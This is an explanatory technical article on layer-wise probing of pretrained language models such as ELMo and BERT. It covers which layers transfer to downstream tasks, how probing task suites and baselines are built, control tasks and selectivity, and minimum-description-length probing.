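# Layer-wise probing of pretrained language models: which layers transfer to downstream tasks, and what the method cannot show

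## Layers, frozen features and transfer

A pretrained language model is a neural network that has learned to predict words from a large body of text before it is given a more specific task. It is made up of layers. Each layer takes in one vector (a list of numbers) for every word of the input and produces a new one, and the model uses the final layer's vectors to predict words. Layer-wise probing tests the vectors from each layer on tasks the model was not trained on and compares the scores.

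Layer-wise probing bears on which layer of a pretrained model should supply the vectors for a new system built for a new task. The last layer is often not the best choice, though it is the obvious default. In *BERT*, the paper that introduced the model of that name, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) compared several options on named entity recognition, the task of marking the names of people, places and organisations in news text. They kept the model's weights fixed, trained a recurrent network on its vectors, and scored the result in F1, which combines the share of names found with the share of reported names that are right, on a scale to 100. The last layer gave 94.9 and the one before it 95.6. Concatenating the last four layers gave 96.1, close to the 96.4 from retraining the whole model.

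As of 2026, it is still an open question which layer to use. *ReverseEOL* (2026) found that the last layer was consistently suboptimal for sentence vectors in three language models of about seven billion parameters, and that the second-to-last layer was usually the best or close to it. *Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations* (2026) proposes a score for picking layers automatically, and the layers it picks outperform the last one. However, in the retrieval experiments of *Your Embedding Model is SMARTer Than You Think* (2026), one model did best at its final layer by more than 2.5 points, while another varied by less than 0.8 points between layers 4 and 28, so the choice hardly mattered.

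The same scores also serve as evidence about what the model encodes. In *Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations*, which set the pattern for this kind of benchmark, Liu, Gardner and colleagues (2019) reason that if a simple classifier can learn to predict a word's part of speech from its vector alone, then the vector encodes the part of speech. That seems fair, but the model may not use that information when it predicts words. *Task- and dataset-specific information in protein language models* (2026), which deals with networks trained on protein sequences, points out that the best layer differs from model to model. Scoring every model at its last layer therefore partly ranks the models by how close that layer is to their best one.

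### Contextual representations and layer 0

Older word vectors, such as GloVe, give each word one vector regardless of context, so "play" has the same vector in a baseball report as in a theatre review. In *Deep contextualized word representations*, Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018) found that the nearest GloVe neighbours of "play" were words such as "playing", "game", "players" and "football", mostly from sport. They then repeated the search with vectors from their own model, ELMo, which depend on the sentence. For "play" in a sentence about a Broadway production, the nearest match was in a sentence about actors with roles in a successful play. For "play" in a sentence about a baseball fielder, the nearest match was in a sentence praising somebody's all-round play.

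A contextual representation is a vector that a model computes for a word from the whole input. A model with several layers produces several of these for each word. Layer 0 is the word's vector before any context has entered. It is a useful baseline because any improvement a higher layer makes on its task score must come from the network's use of the surrounding words or from further processing of the word itself.

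### ELMo

ELMo builds layer 0 from spelling. A small network passes 2,048 filters over the characters of a word and compresses the result to 512 numbers, so that even a word absent from the training text gets a vector. Above this stand two layers of LSTM (long short-term memory), a kind of recurrent network that goes through a sentence one word at a time and carries a running summary along. One pair of LSTM layers runs from left to right and learns to predict the next word. A separate pair runs from right to left and learns to predict the previous one. For a text of words $t_1, \dots, t_N$, training maximises the two log-probabilities together:

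$$\sum_{k=1}^{N} \Big[ \log p(t_k \mid t_1, \dots, t_{k-1}) + \log p(t_k \mid t_{k+1}, \dots, t_N) \Big]$$

ELMo's left-to-right and right-to-left directions share layer 0 and the final prediction step, but each has its own LSTM weights. A word's layer 1 vector places the two directions' outputs from the first LSTM layer side by side, and its layer 2 vector does the same for the second, so each word has three vectors, counting layer 0. Only the system that uses these vectors combines the left context with the right. Peters and colleagues trained the model on about 30 million sentences, mostly news.

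### BERT

BERT is a transformer. An LSTM processes a sentence one word at a time, whereas a transformer layer updates all positions at once through self-attention. Each word's new vector uses a weighted average over the words of the input, including those on both sides. BERT-base has 12 layers, vectors of 768 numbers and 110 million parameters. BERT-large has 24 layers, vectors of 1,024 numbers and 340 million parameters.

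BERT's vocabulary consists of 30,000 words and word pieces, so a rare word is split into several pieces. Layer 0 is the sum of three learned vectors: one for the piece, one for its position in the input, and one for which of two input sentences it belongs to. Unlike ELMo's layer 0, it therefore contains a little information about the word's position, but none about its neighbours. Each transformer block then computes an update and adds it to the running vector at every position. This running vector is called the residual stream, and its value after a block is what people usually mean by that layer's output. Because each block adds to the vector instead of replacing it, the outputs of neighbouring layers tend to be similar.

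Predicting the next word would not work as a training task for a model whose attention runs in both directions, because a word could reach its own prediction through its neighbours. Devlin's group instead picked 15 percent of the word pieces at random and trained the model to recover the originals from the final layer. They replaced 80 percent of the picked pieces with a mask symbol and 10 percent with a random piece, and left 10 percent unchanged, so that the model would not come to depend on a symbol that never appears in ordinary text. A second training task was to predict whether two passages followed one another in the source. The text came from books and English Wikipedia and totalled about 3.3 billion words.

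In both models, the training signal enters at the top. Lower layers change only to improve the final prediction, and no layer is trained directly to represent grammar or names. Liu and colleagues suggest that generally useful features arise incidentally, and that a fixed-size vector has to give some of them up as it becomes more specialised for the pretraining task. If they are right, it is not surprising when the last layer does worse than an earlier one.

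### Three senses of transfer

Transfer means applying what a model learned in pretraining to a different task, called a downstream task. Researchers measure it in at least three ways, and the results can differ widely.

One way is to train a probe on frozen features. To freeze a model is to hold all its weights fixed. The probe is a small classifier, often a linear one, that gets a layer's vector $h$ and nothing else, and turns it into a probability for each label:

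$$p(\text{label} \mid h) = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b)$$

Only the probe's weights $W$ and $b$ change in training. Frozen vectors are also used outside probing. Peters, Ruder and Smith (2019), in *To Tune or Not to Tune?*, use "feature extraction" for any setup that feeds frozen vectors into a downstream model, and their downstream models are large. A good score then depends on both the vectors and the network on top of them, which is why probing studies keep the classifier small. Frozen weights may also have been adapted to the downstream task's text. In most of the original ELMo experiments, the researchers gave the model one more round of word prediction on that text, without the labels, before freezing the weights.

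A zero-shot readout fits nothing to the task at all. The usual example is cosine similarity: run two sentences through the model, make one vector for each, say by averaging over the words, and take

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

as the estimate of how alike they are in meaning. If the number is wrong, no training step can correct it.

Unlike training on frozen features, fine-tuning updates all of the model's weights. It adds a small output layer to the pretrained model and trains the whole network on the downstream labels, so the resulting layers differ from the pretrained ones.

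A layer can do well in one of these senses and badly in another. For example, in *Sentence-BERT*, Reimers and Gurevych (2019) averaged BERT's last-layer vectors over each sentence and used cosine similarity to predict human ratings of how similar two sentences are. The rank correlation with the ratings, times 100, averaged 54.81 over seven datasets, compared with 61.32 for averaged GloVe vectors, which don't depend on context. But when they gave the same vectors to a logistic regression classifier on seven sentence classification tasks, BERT did better than GloVe, with 84.94 percent accuracy against 81.52. The contrast was sharper for the last-layer vector of the special marker that opens every BERT input, which some people use to represent the whole sentence. Its correlation score was 29.19 with cosine similarity, while its accuracy with a classifier was 84.66 percent.

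Reimers and Gurevych explain this by noting that cosine similarity treats all dimensions alike, while a classifier can weight them differently. Suppose, for example, that positive sentences have the vector (10, 1) and negative ones (10, −1). Their cosine similarity is about 0.98, so they are nearly identical by that measure, but a classifier that uses only the second number separates them perfectly.

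This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the readout, because the tasks changed too. Results on one shared dataset, the STS Benchmark of rated sentence pairs, help a little. Cosine similarity on averaged BERT vectors scored 46.35, whereas Peters and colleagues, in their comparison of freezing with fine-tuning, got 82.9 from frozen BERT. They used a different correlation measure, a learned mix of all layers and a sizeable trained network, so the 36-point difference shouldn't all be attributed to the readout. But frozen BERT vectors clearly can support good similarity judgements when a network is trained on them.

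Layers can also be useful for fine-tuning even when probes on them perform poorly. In *Investigating Transferability in Pretrained Language Models*, Tamkin, Singh and colleagues (2020) probed BERT-base on three tasks: judging the sentiment of film reviews, whether a passage answers a question, and whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable. On all three, probes on the first six of its twelve layers performed near chance. The researchers then kept the weights of those six layers, replaced the weights of every layer above with random numbers, and fine-tuned the whole model. Accuracy was much higher than when all layers started with random weights. Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights, which determine how the model processes vectors, and these weights can be useful even when the vectors they currently produce contain no easily read answer. With only a few hundred training examples,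 the probing and fine-tuning results agreed more closely, presumably because fine-tuning then has less chance to change the network.

Fine-tuning is not simply a stronger test of a pretrained model than using its frozen features, since it sometimes scores lower. Peters and colleagues found that fine-tuned BERT beat frozen BERT on paraphrase detection, 84.8 to 78.1, but frozen ELMo beat fine-tuned ELMo, 79.6 to 76.4, on deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

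### The measurement in outline

Layer-wise benchmarks work with frozen models, and with a probe or a zero-shot readout on top. The procedure is short.

1. Freeze the pretrained model.
2. Run the text of each task through it and store the vector that every layer gives to every word. Counting layer 0, that is 3 vectors per word for ELMo, 13 for BERT-base and 25 for BERT-large.
3. For each layer and each task, train a fresh probe on part of the labelled data and score it on the rest, or apply the zero-shot readout.
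4. Compare the scores across layers and across tasks.

A model's layer profile for a task is the list of all its layers' scores on that task, in order of depth. Liu and colleagues drew up these profiles for six models on seventeen tasks. The model has to process the text only once, since its weights never change, and the probes take little compute. One small decision in step 2 is which piece should represent a word that BERT splits into several. Liu and colleagues used the last piece, and Devlin and colleagues used the first in their named entity experiment.

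In the sentence "The children play outside", the correct part-of-speech label for "play" is "verb, present tense". BERT-base produces 13 vectors for "play", each with 768 numbers. The probe for layer 6 multiplies that layer's vector by $W$, adds $b$, and outputs a probability for each of several dozen labels. If "verb, present tense" has the highest probability, the word counts as correct for layer 6. The probe for layer 7 does the same with its own vector, $W$ and $b$, and so on up to layer 12.

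In "The play ended early", by contrast, the word is a noun. ELMo's layer 0 vector for "play" is the same in both sentences, so a probe on layer 0 must give both the same label and get at least one wrong. From layer 1 upwards the vectors differ, and a probe can get both right.

Liu and colleagues' linear probes labelled 93.31 percent of words correctly from ELMo's layer 0, 97.26 percent from layer 1 and 96.45 percent from layer 2. These figures cover the whole test set, a standard collection of hand-labelled news text. The layer 0 figure is high because most words nearly always carry the same label. Adding context in layer 1 removes about three fifths of the remaining errors, and the second LSTM layer reintroduces some. BERT-base went from 89.99 percent at layer 0 to 96.95 at layer 6 and 96.09 at layer 12. Its lower start is probably related to its use of word pieces, since the layer 0 probe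 gets only the last fragment of a split word.

For part-of-speech tagging, one would use layer 1 of ELMo or layer 6 of BERT-base, although using BERT-base's last layer instead lowers accuracy by less than one percentage point. For named entities, the same kind of probe on the same frozen BERT-base performs best at layer 9.

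## How the task suites are built

A task suite is a collection of labelled datasets converted to a common format. A part-of-speech tag belongs to one word, a name may span several, and a grammatical relation links two words that may be far apart. Researchers can compare layers across all these tasks only if the probe receives each one in the same format. The conversion partly determines how hard each task is and what a high score means.

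### Single words and word pairs

Liu and colleagues built their suite around single words and pairs of words. Their preprint reports seventeen tasks, all in English, while the abstract of the conference version reports sixteen.

In token-labelling tasks, the probe labels one word at a time. The simplest is part-of-speech tagging. Another is labelling what a preposition expresses. In "I was booked for 2 nights at this hotel", for example, "for" marks a duration and "at" a place. In one task, event factuality, the probe uses the verb's vector to predict a number instead of a label, on a scale from −3 (the event did not happen) to 3 (it happened). For example, "Jo didn't remember to leave" implies that Jo stayed, whereas "Jo didn't remember leaving" implies that Jo left. The score is the Pearson correlation between predictions and human ratings, times 100.

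In segmentation tasks, the probe has to identify stretches of text, such as names, phrases or grammatical errors. The usual method is to label each word: B if it begins a stretch, I if it continues one, and O if it is outside any stretch. "Maria Lopez moved to New York" becomes B-person, I-person, O, O, B-place, I-place. The probe gets only one word's vector at a time, so it has to label "York" as I-place from that vector alone, without access to the label it gave "New".

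For relations between words, Liu and colleagues feed the probe

$$x = [\,w_1,\; w_2,\; w_1 \odot w_2\,]$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the two vectors number by number. With BERT-base that makes 2,304 numbers. The product is there because a linear probe could not otherwise relate the two words to each other. Its score for a label is

$$a \cdot w_1 + b \cdot w_2 + \sum_i c_i\, w_{1,i}\, w_{2,i}$$

plus a constant. Without the last term, the score is something about the first word plus something about the second. Suppose each vector were a single number, +1 or −1, and the relation held whenever the two numbers agreed. No choice of $a$ and $b$ gets all four cases right, but $a = b = 0$ and $c = 1$ does.

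In some pair tasks, the probe labels a relation that is known to exist. In "The children play outside", "play" is the grammatical head of "children", and the correct label is "subject". In other tasks, the probe predicts whether a relation exists at all, which requires false pairs as well as true ones. Liu and colleagues make one false pair from each true pair by keeping the dependent word and replacing its head with another word chosen at random from the sentence, so (play, children) might become (outside, children). For coreference, where the probe predicts whether two expressions refer to the same thing, they keep the later expression and pair it with an earlier mention of something else.

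The two classes are then equally large, so blind guessing gets 50 percent, but the real baseline is higher. The dependent word appears in both pairs, so it doesn't help tell them apart, but the candidate head can, because verbs are often heads and "the" hardly ever is. GloVe vectors, which contain no information about the sentence, reach 74.14 percent on this task in news text.

### Spans, sentences and longer texts

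*What do you learn from context?* (Tenney, Xia and colleagues, 2019) puts eight tasks into a single format called edge probing. Each example has a sentence, one or two marked spans and a set of correct labels. For part-of-speech tagging, the span is one word. For semantic role labeling, there are two spans, such as "eat" and "strawberry ice cream", and the label is the role the second plays in the event named by the first. The probe combines the vectors within each span into one, feeds the result to a small two-layer network, and makes a yes-or-no decision about each possible label. Each task can therefore be scored with the same metric, F1, computed over all its decisions pooled together, so common labels count for more than rare ones.

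Edge probing gives the probe the spans, so the probe doesn't have to find them. ELMo scores 95.6 on entities in this format, while its best layer scores 82.85 in the suite of Liu and colleagues. The texts and probes also differ, but finding where a name starts and ends is a large part of the usual task. Tenney and colleagues warn that their scores are not comparable with those of systems that have to find the spans. They also build their coreference task differently, using every unrelated pair of mentions in OntoNotes, their main dataset, as a negative example.

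Sentence-level suites use one vector for the whole sentence. SentEval, a toolkit for testing sentence vectors, includes ten probing tasks from *What you can cram into a single vector* (Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2018), designed to isolate simple properties. Two tasks test surface properties, namely sentence length and which of 1,000 chosen words the sentence contains. Others test grammar, such as the depth of the parse tree or whether two neighbouring words have been swapped. The rest test properties closer to meaning, such as the tense of the main verb or whether a random noun or verb has replaced the original one. Each task has 100,000 training sentences from books and 10,000 test sentences.

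Conneau and colleagues tried to block shortcuts by sampling sentences so that tree depth did not simply follow sentence length, and by keeping the main verbs in the tense task's test set out of its training set. But shortcuts remain. In 95.2 percent of the tense examples, most verbs share the main verb's tense, and a plain average of static word vectors reaches 89.1 percent accuracy on the task.

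The labels for several tasks also contain errors because they come from an automatic parser. One of the researchers checked 200 sentences per task by hand and found that only 88 percent of the subject-number labels (singular or plural) were right. An encoder trained to reproduce the same parser's trees still scored 95.1 because it had learned to copy the parser's mistakes.

*Evaluation Benchmarks and Learning Criteria for Discourse-Aware Sentence Representations* (Chen, Chu and Gimpel, 2019) presents DiscoEval, a task suite about a sentence's place in a longer text. Its seven groups of tasks include naming the logical relation between two sentences, putting two sentences in order, and detecting whether one sentence in a six-sentence paragraph comes from elsewhere. The input for the relation task is the two sentence vectors, $x_1$ and $x_2$, with their product and absolute difference, while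 the input for ordering is $[x_1, x_2, x_1 - x_2]$.

The difference in that second format adds nothing for a linear classifier, which can already subtract, so the score is again a sum of separate terms, one for each sentence. Such a probe can learn that a sentence starting with "These functions" seldom comes first, but that judgment cannot depend on whether the other sentence introduced any functions. A similar task, finding a displaced sentence's original position among five, has the same limitation. On that task, where chance is 20 percent, an encoder trained by Chen and colleagues scored 43.2 percent from the displaced sentence alone and 47.3 percent with the other four added. On the six-sentence task, where guessing gives 50 percent and a human scored 87.0, the linear probe scored 52.0. Adding a hidden layer of 2,000 units raised this to 61.0, so Chen and colleagues use that probe for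 this task only.

More recent suites are much larger. Holmes (Waldis et al., 2024) gathers about 200 probing datasets on 66 linguistic phenomena, and FlashHolmes is a version that needs less compute. *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding* (2026) applies FlashHolmes to small, large and compressed language models and lists the number of datasets by category: 19 on morphology, 75 on syntax, 67 on semantics, 28 on discourse and 19 on reasoning. Much of the material is older, including sentence tasks by Conneau and colleagues, and has been converted to a common format.

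MTEB, the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark, tests vectors for practical uses such as search and clustering, not for grammar. *MTEB* (2022) covers eight types of task with up to 15 datasets each, in 112 languages. Its multilingual successor, *MMTEB* (2025), covers more than 500 tasks and over 1,000 languages, and draws from them one broad multilingual benchmark and two regional ones, for Indic and European languages. Most MTEB tasks need no classifier. In retrieval, the evaluator ranks documents by how similar their vectors are to the query's vector, then scores the ranking. The main exception is classification, which requires fitting a logistic regression.

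| Suite | Size | Input unit | Metric | Training on the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 17 tasks | one word or a word pair | accuracy, F-scores for segmentation, one Pearson correlation | linear probe |
| Edge probing (Tenney and colleagues) | 8 tasks | one or two marked spans | F1 | span pooling and a two-layer network |
| SentEval probing tasks (Conneau and colleagues) | 10 tasks | one sentence | accuracy | small network or logistic regression |
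| DiscoEval (Chen and colleagues) | 7 task groups | one to six sentences or text segments | accuracy | logistic regression, with a hidden layer for one group |
| Holmes and FlashHolmes | about 200 datasets | words, spans, sentences or text pairs | F1 or correlation | linear probe |
| *MTEB* | 8 task types | sentences or documents | differs by task type | none for most types |
| *MMTEB* | over 500 tasks | sentences or documents | differs by task type | none for most types |

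### What each baseline rules out

Whether a score of 90 is good depends on what a probe can score without the layer under test. In the suite of Liu and colleagues, a linear probe on GloVe tags 90.49 percent of words in news text with the right part of speech, but scores 53.22 on named entities. GloVe gives a word the same vector in every context, so this baseline measures how well a probe can do from the word alone. A layer that scores no higher gives no evidence that context helped. On coreference, GloVe scores 72.96, slightly above every individual layer of the original ELMo.

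GloVe, however, was trained on different text and has shorter vectors than ELMo or BERT, so some of the gap may have nothing to do with context. Layer 0 of the same model is the fairer comparison. Averaged over the edge-probing tasks, Tenney and colleagues got 69.1 from GloVe, 75.4 from ELMo's layer 0 and 84.4 from a mix of all its layers. About six points of ELMo's 15-point lead over GloVe are therefore already present at layer 0, where the word vectors are built from spelling without context.

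Comparing full ELMo with its layer 0 does not show what kind of context produced the gain. On classifying the relation between two things mentioned in a sentence, full ELMo beats layer 0 by 22 points. Tenney and colleagues recovered more than 70 percent of that gain by giving the layer 0 probe an unordered list of the words in the sentence, since a word like "caused" is often enough to identify the relation. Much of the gain may therefore not reflect an understanding of how the two things are connected. Tenney and colleagues also let a probe combine each word's layer 0 vector with those of the two words on each side, and across all tasks this closed 79 percent of the gap between layer 0 and full ELMo.

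An untrained network helps test whether pretraining matters, since an LSTM with random weights still mixes information from neighbouring words. In Conneau and colleagues' replaced-word task, averaged static vectors scored 54.2 percent, near chance. One of their LSTM encoders, trained to translate English into French, scored 73.2 percent, but the same encoder with random weights scored 73.3 percent. Without the random-weights result, the trained encoder's score would have suggested that translation had taught it something about plausible sentences.

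Researchers build this baseline in different ways. Tenney and colleagues kept ELMo's trained layer 0 and replaced everything above it with random orthonormal matrices, which by themselves preserve the lengths of vectors and the angles between them. This did considerably better than layer 0 alone, but the learned weights still accounted for over 70 percent of ELMo's gain. Liu and colleagues instead used a completely untrained ELMo. Its average score fell from 52.14 at layer 0 to 39.26 at layer 1, while the pretrained model's rose from 64.40 to 79.05. Tenney and colleagues' version is harder to beat and more informative about what the upper layers learned.

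Comparing a probe with the best earlier system built for the task without pretrained vectors gives a sense of how much there was to extract. On grammatical error detection, a linear probe on BERT-large scored 46.46, above the previous best of 39.83 (or 34.76, as Liu and colleagues report in another table). On named entities, a probe on the same model's best layer scored 84.44, below the 91.38 of a specialised system. The shortfall could mean that the information is missing from the vectors, or only that a linear probe cannot extract it.

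### Averaging unlike scores

Liu and colleagues report an average of 84.09 for BERT-base over ten of their columns, which combines accuracies, F-scores and a correlation. They use the best layer for each column separately, so no single layer of BERT has that average, and it does not show which layer is best overall.

Averaging scores across tasks is a problem because a one-point gain represents a different amount of improvement depending on the task. Going from 96 to 97 percent accuracy removes a quarter of the errors, while going from 40 to 41 percent removes one in sixty. A correlation doesn't measure the share of right answers, because predictions that are all too high by the same amount still correlate perfectly with the truth. A correlation of 0.75 also corresponds to 56 percent of the variance, so reporting the squared value would change the average without any change in the predictions.

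When scores are averaged across tasks, the tasks on which layers differ most have the most influence on which layer ranks first. For BERT-base, Liu and colleagues report 21 scores per layer, since several tasks have more than one dataset or set of labels. Layer 9 has the highest average over all 21, at 83.07, followed by layer 8 at 82.99. Without grammatical error detection and the task of finding the parts joined by "and" or "or", layer 8 leads by 87.29 to 87.23. Those two tasks affect the ranking this much because their scores vary by roughly 30 points across layers, compared with 7 for part of speech. Differences of 0.06 or 0.08 points do not matter in practice, but a ranking of layers by average score would not show how close the layers are.

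Scores near zero cause the opposite problem. *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces* (2025) reports BERT scores for the discourse part of FlashHolmes, including 0.695 on coreference and 0.031 on a task about the number of discourse units in a text. Doubling the second score would barely change the average.

Using a single metric for every task makes scores only partly comparable, because noise also differs between tasks. BERT-large beats ELMo by an average of 2.9 F1 points in edge probing. More than a quarter of that comes from one of the ten datasets, a small set of difficult pronouns on which BERT-large's score is uncertain by about 6 points either way. Subtracting a baseline from each score and dividing by the distance from the baseline to the ceiling would make tasks more comparable, but the result would depend on the choice of baseline and ceiling.

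Even if scores were perfectly comparable, someone would still have to choose which tasks to include. Chen and colleagues tested each layer of BERT-base on both SentEval, including its applied tasks such as sentiment and similarity, and their own DiscoEval. Instead of averaging scores, they found the best layer for each task and averaged the layer numbers. The mean for BERT-base was 5.0 on SentEval and 8.9 on DiscoEval, while for ELMo it was 0.8 and 1.3. This method has its own flaw, because a suite with one task best at layer 2 and another at layer 12 would average to layer 7, which may be good at neither. Still, units of measurement can't easily explain BERT-base's gap of almost four layers between the two suites, since the model and the way of making sentence vectors were the same.

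Task weighting can have a similar effect within one suite. Discourse makes up 28 of the 208 datasets in Holmes's five categories, so it has 13 percent of the weight in an average over datasets and 20 percent in an average over categories. If discourse probes in Holmes do best on deep layers, as they do in DiscoEval, the second average will tend to peak at a deeper layer than the first, even though both use the same probes.

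## Reading a layer with a trained classifier

A layer's score on any of these tasks also depends on the classifier that reads it. Researchers who probe the same vectors with different classifiers can disagree about what the vectors contain, so it matters how a classifier learns and how much of the task it can do on its own.

### Training one probe

The Penn Treebank is a collection of news text that linguists labelled by hand, with 45 part-of-speech labels and about 950,000 words of training text. After storing one vector per word from a layer of BERT-base, a researcher has three steps left.

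1. Fit the probe, $\mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b)$, on the training words. $W$ has a row of 768 numbers for each label and $b$ has one number per label, which makes 34,605 numbers to fit.
2. After each pass through the training text, score the probe on separate development sentences, and stop when the score no longer improves. Liu and colleagues allow up to 50 passes and give up after three without progress.
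3. Score the probe on test sentences that played no part in the training.

Fitting the probe means looking for the $W$ and $b$ that minimise the cross-entropy loss, an average penalty over the $n$ training words:

$$\mathcal{L}(W,b) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 p(y_i \mid h_i)$$

Here $h_i$ is the vector of word $i$ and $y_i$ its correct label. The loss for a word is 0.15 bits if the probe gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, 1 bit at 0.5 and 6.6 bits at 0.01, so it is largest when the probe is confidently wrong. Most software uses the natural logarithm, which changes the unit but not the best $W$ and $b$. The error for each label is the probability the probe gave it minus the target probability, which is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others. Each training step changes that label's row of $W$ by a small multiple of $h_i$, in the direction that reduces the error.

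With a linear probe, this loss has no suboptimal local minima where training could get stuck, so different random starting values lead to nearly the same probe. This is not guaranteed for a probe with a hidden layer.

The method has hardly changed since 2019. *Psychological Concept Neurons* (2026) fits the same softmax classifier to every layer of large language models. It uses the Big Five personality traits as labels and the last token's vector to represent the whole sentence.

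### When the score is low

A low score can mean either that the vectors lack the information or that the probe is too weak to extract it. Liu and colleagues tried to tell which by using stronger probes on the original ELMo. They chose four tasks: recognizing named entities, detecting grammatical errors, finding the parts joined by "and" or "or" (conjuncts), and naming the type of phrase three levels above a word in the parse tree (its great-grandparent). One of the stronger probes was a multilayer perceptron (MLP) with a hidden layer of 1,024 units between the vector and the labels. Another was a 200-unit LSTM with a linear classifier on top. They trained the LSTM on the task and ran it from left to right over the sentence's ELMo vectors.

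The MLP and the LSTM have roughly a million weights each, but the MLP gets one word's vector at a time, while the LSTM can also use information from earlier words. Both should improve on the linear probe about equally if that probe was merely too weak, and the LSTM should do better if the word's own vector lacks information needed for the task. To estimate how high scores could go, Liu and colleagues also trained a much larger network, with two bidirectional LSTM layers followed by an MLP.

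| Task | Linear probe | MLP | Largest network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named entities | 82.85 | 87.19 | 90.05 |
| Grammatical errors | 29.37 | 47.45 | 48.34 |
| Conjuncts | 38.72 | 55.09 | 87.07 |
| Great-grandparent | 67.50 | 78.80 | 90.38 |

The small LSTM scored 48.90 on grammatical error detection, hardly better than the MLP, and the two were also close on named entities. The MLP used the same single vectors as the linear probe but scored 18 points higher on error detection. The low linear scores on these two tasks are therefore weak evidence of what ELMo's vectors contain.

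On conjuncts the LSTM did far better than the MLP, and on great-grandparents it scored 84.96. Liu and colleagues conclude that the pretrained vectors do not capture the information these two tasks need. That is plausible for conjuncts, but too strong for great-grandparents, where the hidden layer alone added 11.3 points and the LSTM only another 6.2. A larger MLP might also have extracted more information. Since the LSTM's only input was ELMo's vectors, the information it used was in the sentence's vectors, even if it was not readily available from the vector for the word in question.

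A probe can show that a layer contains information, but however strong the probe, its failure doesn't show that the information is absent, because a stronger one might find it. For this reason, *Excess Separability* (2026), which uses probes to detect whether a model was trained on a benchmark's questions, treats a negative result from a linear probe as weak evidence of absence.

### When the score is high

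High scores are ambiguous too. A probe can easily identify the word "the" from its vector, and "the" is nearly always a determiner. The probe could therefore memorise that label from the training data, even if the model had no representation of determiners as a class. With enough training data, a sufficiently flexible probe could do this for every common word.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measure how much a probe can memorise in this way. Their control task gives each word in the vocabulary a random label, drawn with about the same frequencies as the real labels. Every occurrence of the word keeps that label, whatever the context. If "play" happens to draw "preposition", then it is a preposition both in "The children play outside" and in "The play ended early". Nothing about English helps to predict these labels, so the probe has to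 identify each word from its vector and memorise the answer. It can do no better than chance on words that never occurred in training. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{real labels}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{random labels}}$$

The results strongly favoured simple probes. On ELMo's layer 1, a linear probe and an MLP with 1,000 hidden units tagged parts of speech almost equally well, at 97.2 and 97.3 percent. But the MLP got 92.8 percent of the random labels right, compared with 71.2 percent for the linear probe, which shows that it was much more able to memorise. Shrinking the MLP's hidden layer to 10 units cut its random-label accuracy to 80.6 percent but lowered its part-of-speech accuracy only to 97.2 percent. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, did not make the MLP more selective.

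Hewitt and Liang then compared ELMo's two contextual layers. They added a baseline that passes ELMo's layer 0 through an LSTM with random weights.

| Probe | Vectors | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | untrained LSTM | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| Linear | ELMo layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear | ELMo layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| MLP | untrained LSTM | 97.1 | 95.5 | 1.6 |
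| MLP | ELMo layer 1 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP | ELMo layer 2 | 97.0 | 88.2 | 8.8 |

Probes on layer 1 are slightly more accurate, but those on layer 2 are more selective. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to recover from layer 1, which is closer to the word vectors, and that probes may use it as a shortcut. If so, layer 1's higher accuracy would not prove that it represents parts of speech better.

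Layer 2 does not clearly represent parts of speech better either. With the linear probe, its accuracy on real labels is 0.6 points lower than layer 1's, and its selectivity is higher only because its accuracy on random labels is 6 points lower. A layer can therefore have higher selectivity because words are harder to identify from it, without representing grammar any better. The swap also does not hold for every probe, although Hewitt and Liang describe it as consistent across all of them. When the task was to find each word's grammatical head, only the MLP showed the swap. Their simplest probe had a selectivity of 6.7 on layer 1 and 6.2 on layer 2.

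Other researchers have questioned the control task itself. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues point out in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) that a lookup table solves the task as well as any probe can, so selecting for selectivity means choosing probes that are bad at memorising. They see no reason to penalise memorising, since learning a language involves a good deal of it. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the assumption that only the probe can learn random labels. Its method, which prompts the language model for the answer, scored 74.48 percent on a part-of-speech control task. That made it look unselective, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The score on random labels depends on the vectors as well as the probe, as the ELMo results also show.

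Control tasks are still common, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still presents selectivity as the check on probe accuracy. But researchers now fit the control to the shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) takes vectors from a model's written-out reasoning and trains probes to predict which of them help the model when copied into a run where it must answer directly. Vectors from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting a vector's position. One control gives all vectors at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among vectors at the same position. All 50 probes in the main experiments beat the shuffled control, so position alone cannot explain their scores. The average margin was 0.284 for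 one model and 0.263 for the other, on a scale where chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1.

### Codelength

Accuracy does not measure how hard it is for a probe to extract the labels from the vectors. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) proposes a measure that does. Alice has the vectors and the labels, Bob has only the vectors, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If both have a probe that gives the correct label a probability $p$, an efficient code needs $-\log_2 p$ bits to send that label. The total for all the labels is the cross-entropy loss again, summed instead of averaged. But Bob does not start with a trained probe, so the measure must also include the bits he needs to get one.

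In their online code, Alice sends the first $t_1$ labels without any model, at $\log_2 K$ bits each for $K$ possible labels. Alice and Bob then train identical probes on those labels, and Alice uses the probe to encode the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far, and continue until Bob has all the labels. If $\theta_i$ is the probe trained on the first $t_i$ examples and the last block ends at $t_S = n$, the total is

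$$L_{\text{online}} = t_1 \log_2 K \;-\; \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \; \sum_{j=t_i+1}^{t_{i+1}} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}(y_j \mid h_j)$$

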